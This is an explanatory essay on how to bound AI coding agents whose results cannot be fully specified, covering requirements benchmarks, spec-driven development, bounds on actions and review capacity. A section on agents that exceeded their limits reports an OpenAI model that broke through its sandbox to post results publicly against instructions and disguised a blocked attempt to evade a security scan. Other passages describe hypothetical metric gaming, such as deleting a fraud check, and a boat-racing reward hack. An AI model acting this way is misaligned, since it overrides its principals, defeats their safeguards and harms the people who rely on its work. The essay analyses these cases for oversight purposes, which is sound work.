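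Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the code would be easy to maintain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed similar shares of Peng and colleagues' test cases. On average, GPT-5.5's programs had about one and a half times as many lines as the originals, while Claude Opus 4.8's had nearly ten times as many, though a few enormous programs may account for much of that average. The difference would matter to a client paying for changes over the next five years, but the tests don't measure it.

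### Asking before coding or during it

When Li and colleagues tested two models on the 100 Upwork tasks, both did worse if they could alternate between asking questions and coding, as agile teams do, than if they asked all their questions first. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suspect that once the agents had written code based on a guess, they confused the guess with the later answer.

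This is weak support for settling requirements first, as in waterfall. The two models were the cheapest of the nine, at about 10 cents per task, and a stronger model might keep track of changes better. The simulated client also only answered questions and never tried the unfinished software or changed its requirements, so the experiment left out the main benefit of working in iterations.

In all the experiments on missing requirements, the researchers started with a complete description and hid part of it, so they measured only how well an agent can get information out of a client that already has it. In the earlier clinic example, the receptionists didn't know they wanted to search across all doctors until they used the booking screen, so no question from an agent would have revealed that requirement.

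In the real Upwork conversations where clients added requirements after the first request, an average of 69 percent of these additions came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, either because nobody had asked or because the client had learned something or changed their mind. Li and colleagues didn't separate these reasons, and they used the client's final version as the requirement. They also left out design work that was hard to judge objectively, so the benchmark probably overstates how well agents do freelance work.

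### When the old program is the specification

A port avoids most of these problems, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how he had used coding agents to port Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents used the old program and its tests as the specification, and moved 535,496 lines in 11 days.

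Nobody had to interview a client about what Bun should do, because the old version could settle even questions that its tests didn't cover. Peng and colleagues used the same idea to make their benchmark's test cases, running the original programs and saving the output.

Sumner was describing his own project, and a program can pass all its old tests yet behave differently in cases nobody tested. Even if the port was a complete success, it shows how fast agents can work when the difficult decisions are already in the code. It is weak evidence of how long they would need to build a tool like Bun for someone still deciding what it should do.

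The difference matters when a company estimates what agents can do for it. A bank that wants its accounting system rewritten in a newer language can reasonably compare itself with Bun if it has good tests and wants the system to behave the same way. A clinic that wants its first booking system is much closer to the Upwork clients, and the agent may need several attempts.

### Does spec-driven development bring waterfall back?

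When there is no old program to copy, someone has to write the specification. In spec-driven development, a team keeps a written specification for the agent to work from, instead of giving it instructions one message at a time. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's Spec Kit, which divides the work into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and the implementation. Amazon's coding tool Kiro takes a similar approach.

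Critics object that this is waterfall again, because the order of the steps and the risk are nearly the same. If the client can't know what it wants before using the software, a longer specification only gives the agent more detailed instructions for building the wrong thing.

Supporters reply that waterfall was risky because building took so long. Royce thought a trial version might take 10 months, but an agent can build one in far less time. If the client doesn't like it, the team changes the specification and the agent builds the program again.

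The costs in the Upwork experiment support part of this reply. GPT-6 Astra used an average of $5.39 of computing per task, on jobs for which clients had paid freelancers at least $4,000. At that price, a client could throw away ten versions for about $54. But somebody also has to try each version and decide what is wrong with it. If two of the clinic's employees each spend three hours on this, at $60 an hour, a round costs $360 for their time and about $5 for the agent. Ten rounds cost about $3,650, almost all of it for the employees' time.

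Rebuilding therefore makes a specification easy to revise only if the client can quickly see what needs to change. Peng and colleagues successfully used rebuilding to refine their benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.8 build each program from the written requirements, looked at which tests failed, corrected the requirements or the tests, and repeated the process until the two agreed. They could always check what was right against the original program. The clinic has to rely on its receptionists, who must fit the checking around looking after patients.

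The reply is also weaker once people depend on the software. Wang and Liu describe an online shop that records every order as either "active" or "cancelled". Later, the shop wants to distinguish orders that customers cancelled from those that expired because nobody paid in time. An agent can quickly add a third status throughout the code, but if the shop never recorded why orders were cancelled, regenerating the code won't reveal which of last year's orders had expired. Somebody also has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after an order expires, and the payments team may want a different answer from the sales team.

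Wang and Liu's proposal, progressive specification, concerns how much detail a team should work out before handing a task to an agent. They present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The benchmarks don't settle the question either, because none compares Spec Kit or Kiro with a less formal way of working.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Peng and colleagues, which compared giving agents the short request plus a long, complete list of the client's answers with giving them one coherent requirements document. Four of the six models did better with the document. That is a good reason to rewrite the specification whenever something changes instead of adding notes at the end. But the result doesn't show how much of the document a client should write before seeing a first version of the software.

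## How can an agent's work be bounded when its result cannot be fully specified?

A clinic that can't describe its booking system completely can still decide how much a coding agent may spend on it, which files the agent may change and when a person has to look at the work. It can set four kinds of bound:

- A bound on the result states what the finished software must do.
- A bound on resources caps the money, time or tokens the agent may use.
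- A bound on permitted actions limits what the agent may read, change, buy or publish along the way.
- A bound on continuation makes the agent stop at a set point until a person has reviewed the work.

### One task, four bounds

An online shop might ask an agent to "make checkout faster" and set a target of 300 milliseconds, down from 700. A fraud check, which compares each order with known patterns of card theft, takes 420 of the 700 milliseconds. The agent could meet the target by deleting the check, which would cut checkout to 280 milliseconds, and nothing in the request forbids this.

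The shop can bound the result more tightly by adding a test that every order still goes through the fraud check. But the agent could also save time by no longer storing the tax record of each sale, or by confirming orders before checking the stock. The owner can test for these too, but only if she thinks of them.

A limit of $50 and six hours stops an agent that keeps working without making progress. It doesn't stop the agent from deleting the fraud check, which takes a few minutes. A tight budget may make the deletion more likely, because a better solution, such as running the check while the customer is still typing an address, takes more work.

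The $50 also covers only the cost of running the agent. If the agent can rent servers, it might speed up checkout by renting one for $3,000 a month. To prevent this, the shop needs to limit what the agent may do, for example by banning purchases. It could also let the agent edit only the checkout files, and stop it from merging its work into the code that runs the live shop.

Limiting which files the agent can edit doesn't guarantee that the fraud check will still run, because the agent can delete the line in the checkout code that calls it. The limit also rules out some good solutions, such as editing the check to make it faster.

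The ban on merging limits how far the agent's work can go, because somebody has to approve the change before customers see it. A reviewer who notices that checkout no longer calls the fraud check will probably object, even if nobody wrote that requirement down. Like a client's right to stop after each iteration, review can enforce requirements that nobody thought of before the work began. Review also takes a person's time, and it fails if the reviewer isn't paying attention.

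| Bound | Setting for the checkout task | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Under 300 milliseconds, with a fraud check on every order | Skipping the fraud check | Dropping the tax record |
| Resources | $50 and six hours | Endless failed attempts | A quick, harmful shortcut |
| Permitted actions | Checkout files only, no purchases | Renting an expensive server | Deleting the line that calls the fraud check |
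| Continuation | A person reviews the change before merging | A missing step the reviewer recognises | A missing step the reviewer overlooks |

The shop can also limit the damage from a mistake that gets past all four by first giving the new checkout to only 5 percent of its customers. Suppose it takes 2,000 orders a day, worth $60 each, and 1 percent more of them are fraudulent without the check. The shop would lose $1,200 a day if every customer had the new checkout, but about $60 a day if only 5 percent did, until somebody noticed. The loss could be larger if thieves found and exploited the gap.

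### The case that useful AI work is naturally bounded

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that most valuable AI work would come in bounded pieces. He was responding to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues a broad goal and resists interference. Drexler thought people would mostly want services, such as translation or aircraft design. A good service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and taking over more resources or running indefinitely would make it worse at its job.

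Translation is Drexler's clearest example of a bounded task. The system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but that doesn't widen the task. Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation, so Drexler concluded that a system can stay focused on a task without a formal specification of it. He expected the same to hold for much of medical research.

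He wrote that developers conventionally limit an objective by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. These cover three of the four bounds in the checkout example. For the fourth, he proposed that a system should consult people when it expects them to care about an action but isn't sure they would approve. It could learn what people care about from news, law, fiction and other records of how they judge each other's behaviour.

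Such a system might well predict that a shop would object to losing its fraud check. But Drexler noted that a model of human approval can evaluate only the consequences somebody has predicted. If the faster checkout sometimes charges customers twice on slow phones, and neither the agent nor anyone else foresees this, the model won't prevent it.

Translation is also unusually easy to bound because a translated text does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas a coding agent runs commands, some of which take effect immediately. Drexler's argument makes it plausible that companies can divide most coding work into bounded tasks, but they still have to choose the limits and enforce them.

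He also distinguished tactical decisions, where speed may justify handing control to AI, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to weigh advice. In the checkout task, choosing how to store the results of a database query is tactical, while deciding how much fraud to accept for a faster checkout is closer to strategic. The agent can make the decision about fraud while appearing only to choose a storage method, so the shop may not realise it has handed over an important decision.

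### The case that agents will outcompete tools

The writer Gwern is much less optimistic about keeping people in control of each step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against trying to make AI safe by restricting it to "tools", which only provide information while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents that act for themselves to outcompete these tools.

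One is economic. Speeding up one step of a process makes the remaining steps a larger share of the total time, so the shop gains more by dropping human review as the agent gets faster. If the agent needs six hours for the checkout task and a person needs two to review it, the job takes eight hours. An agent ten times as fast would cut this to 2.6 hours, with review taking up 77 percent of the time. Even an infinitely fast agent could make the whole job only four times as fast, because the review would still take two hours.

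People may also become less useful as reviewers. Gwern's essay gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to the essay, human players' mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn and reason. A system can get better results with less computation if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

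*Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking an AI tool for the best plan that its owner can carry out with their money and other resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

The economic argument is convincing about tools that only give advice, and the spread of coding agents supports it. But it doesn't show that agents will have no bounds, because an agent that can edit up to twenty files and spend up to $50 without asking is still an agent. The learning argument is weaker here, because a system can choose its own training examples without permission to change a shop's live code.

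Competition also puts more pressure on some bounds than on others. A spending cap or a ban on purchases adds almost no delay until the agent reaches it. Review takes time on every task, so a company in a hurry will probably weaken the bound on continuation first. For basic AI research, Drexler addressed this problem by separating participation, where a person acts inside the process and may delay it, from monitoring, where a person watches from outside and steps in only if necessary. He treated applications that directly affect the world as a separate and harder problem, and changing a shop's checkout is one such application.

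### What human contractors fill in for themselves

A shop that hired a programmer to make checkout faster probably wouldn't have to tell her to keep the fraud check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, asked why this works with people and whether it could work with AI. They started from the reward function, a rule that scores a system's actions so that training can favour those with high scores. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

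"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that a reward function is like an incomplete contract and is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every situation, describing each one takes effort, and nobody knows how to measure some of what they want. Designers may also release a system intending to improve the reward later, just as parties to a contract may leave a question open because they expect to know more when it comes up.

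The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for it or fire her, other people would criticise her, and she would feel guilty. The law and shared norms add an unwritten term to her contract.

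A rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem, because the right choice depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical supplies that injured people urgently need, the worker should probably knock over the vase if she has to, but perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what a particular community would condemn in a particular situation, and count that against an action when choosing what to do, rather than rely on a fixed list of norms.

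The second half of this proposal is harder to apply to AI than to people. The researchers accept that outside penalties, such as damages or the loss of future work, seem difficult to transfer. They see more promise in something like guilt, where the system assigns a negative value to any action it predicts people would judge wrong. They present this as a conjecture and a research programme, and report no experiment that tests it.

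They also draw a more practical lesson from the economics of jobs with several goals. If an employer can measure only one goal, a large reward for it may draw effort away from the others. For example, bonuses for completed repairs can lead car mechanics to recommend repairs the customer doesn't need. A smaller reward for the easily measured goal may then be better.

This is a reason for the shop to ask for a checkout time under 300 milliseconds rather than the fastest checkout possible. Once the agent reaches 290, it gains nothing by cutting another step. But it might still delete the fraud check if that is the easiest way to get below 300.

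### Does an unspecified result mean an unlimited agent?

A client can limit an agent's work even when nobody can fully specify the result. Under an hourly contract with a ceiling, a client buys software it can't yet describe but limits the time and money spent on it. In the same way, it can give an agent a vague request and a budget of $50.

The ceiling limits only what the client pays, however, so a vendor with a $40,000 ceiling could still lose all of a clinic's patient records on the first day. Clients accept this risk partly because the law, professional habits and the vendor's fear of losing business constrain the vendor in ways the contract does not. An agent with the same budget and no other bounds is less constrained than the vendor.

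Clients also have a good reason to want agents that fill gaps without asking. If each question takes an employee ten minutes, at $60 an hour, it costs the shop $10. Let p be the chance that the agent would guess correctly, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c.

If the agent would guess correctly 90 percent of the time, it should ask only when a wrong guess would cost more than $100. It should choose a button's colour without asking. But even if it is 99 percent sure that the shop doesn't need the fraud check, it should ask, because a 1 percent chance of losing $1,200 in a single day is an expected loss of $12, which is more than the $10 cost of asking.

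This rule only works if the agent recognises that it is making a choice and can roughly estimate the possible loss. An agent that treats the fraud check as just another slow function won't ask about it.

Bounds can also weaken gradually under this rule. As agents get better at guessing, fewer questions are worth $10. A client that has approved 50 sensible requests in a row may reasonably stop reading them, or widen the agent's permissions so that it interrupts less often. But the client's experience comes mostly from ordinary choices, so it may be weak evidence about the rare choice that could cause a large loss.

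Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss using an agent's questions as a sign that it can be trusted, though they have more advanced systems in mind. They reason that a system should lose less by accepting human corrections if its aims already match the human's. They warn that simply counting the questions wouldn't work, because a system could ask often about things that hardly matter to it and act without asking on the rest.

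### Where the comparison with a contractor fails

The comparison with contracts is useful for thinking about limits on money and time. It is less reliable as a guide to what an agent will do within those limits:

- An agent can't pay for its mistakes. De Beers recovered £1.4 million from Atos, but a coding agent has no money and can't be a defendant. The client would have to claim against the company that supplied the agent, which may have excluded most liability in its terms of service.
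- An agent doesn't lose future income when a client is unhappy. In the model Olken explains, a vendor works honestly because it wants the next project. The company that sells the agent does care about its reputation, but one bad result among millions may hardly affect it.
- An agent earns no wages, so it has no reason to add hours to the bill. The company that sells the tokens may profit from the extra steps. An agent also doesn't get tired or bored, which might make a human programmer give up on a bad idea.
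- An agent works much faster. A client that reviews a human team every two weeks sees a manageable amount of work each time. An agent can produce that much in a day, so the same interval allows far more mistakes to build up.
- An agent can run as many copies at once. If three independent contractors each had a 5 percent chance of missing the importance of the fraud check, all three would miss it about once in 8,000 tries. Three copies of the same model may share the same blind spot, so the chance could be close to 5 percent.

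An agent is in some ways easier to bound than a vendor, because the shop can impose conditions that few vendors would accept. It can record every command the agent runs, test the agent's work on a copy of the shop and throw the copy away, and stop the agent at any moment without paying a fee or leaving a team idle.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to another apparent advantage of AI systems, which is that they in principle have only the goal their designer gave them, while a contractor has her own interests. But a conflict arises whenever the stated goal differs from what the designer wanted. In the checkout task, the agent can meet the 300-millisecond target at the shop's expense, even though it has nothing to gain for itself.

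### Agents that went beyond their limits

A bound on permitted actions works only if the agent respects it or can't get around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got around such bounds. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, which OpenAI used for internal messaging, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub.

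The model followed the contest's instructions. Its working environment was supposed to block the outside access needed to post the results, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and posted them. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

The model had found a significantly better training method, so the run would have passed a test of the result alone. The two sets of instructions conflicted, but a human employee would probably have understood that her employer's instruction came first. She would also have taken the blocked connection as a sign that she wasn't supposed to post.

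OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Reviewing an agent's work afterward can stop the agent from continuing but can't make people forget what it has published. Companies therefore have more reason to require approval before an agent takes actions they can't undo, such as publishing, paying or deleting the only copy of something.

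In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scan blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing so the scan wouldn't recognise it. It stated this purpose openly, both to the user and in its written reasoning.

This matters for the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield because the model had enough information to recognise the barrier and describe how it was getting around it. A system also has to act on its knowledge of what people permit, so improving that knowledge would not have been enough.

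OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is inadequate for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. This limits when the agent can continue, and takes up a person's time only when the monitor finds something suspicious.

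OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, though OpenAI gave no counts, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a failed attempt to access computing resources that belonged to other employees, which some companies would take more seriously. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, but it might not notice one that the monitor also missed.

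OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often, which it says did not weaken them. The complaint about interruptions came up within weeks, even at a company that had just seen what the model could do.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents exceed their limits, because OpenAI chose which examples to describe and didn't publish the number of runs without problems. But the cases show that an instruction alone is a weak bound, and that a technical barrier can also fail if the agent has enough time to look for a way around it. A time limit can therefore reinforce a bound on permitted actions. If OpenAI had stopped the contest run after half an hour, the model might not have found the weakness.

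### How much can people review?

Of the ways to bound an agent's work, review depends least on predicting what could go wrong, but reviewers need enough time to understand the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied review at a business software company that encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools and set no limit on tokens. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

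The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so its total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
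| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

If the company started with 1,000 changes a month, about 110 of them had no human review. By the end, about 990 of 3,100 had none. Reviewers commented on about 650 changes, up from 390, so they were doing more careful review in total but couldn't keep up with the volume. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

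People don't seem to have reviewed AI-written changes less carefully than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. After the goal was announced, they also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the number of changes and from the company's decision to automate much of the checking.

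Less human review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss many problems. If an agent stopped storing tax records, for example, the shop might not notice until the end of the year. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden decline. They also studied only one company, which was unusually well prepared for AI, so results elsewhere may differ.

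Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that share hardly changed after coding agents appeared. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few very active people may account for it.

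The rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI does not explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less review in its sample of open-source projects, where most changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these changes came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and projects approved work from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. We would expect the opposite, since newcomers are less likely to know what a project needs. The review rates in the two studies may differ because they sampled different projects.

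A recorded approval also doesn't guarantee control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A reviewer who has two minutes to read a change to the checkout code has the right to reject it but may not notice that the fraud check is gone. Gwern calls people in this position "rubberstamps". A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so He and colleagues' figures can't show how many of the approvals without comments were rubber stamps.

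AI reviewers can do part of the work without running out of time. But an AI reviewer given the same incomplete request as the coding agent may also see nothing wrong with a checkout that takes 280 milliseconds. The reviewer is more useful if the shop gives it information the coding agent didn't have, such as a list of the steps required for every order.

He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. If the shop has two reviewers who can each study six changes a day, and its agents produce 40, it can limit the agents to 12 or let 28 through with only automated checks. If it does the latter, it has to identify the 12 that most need human review. Titles are a poor guide, because the change that removes the fraud check will probably be titled "improve checkout speed". It is safer to require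 human review for any change to the code that handles payments, orders or customer data.
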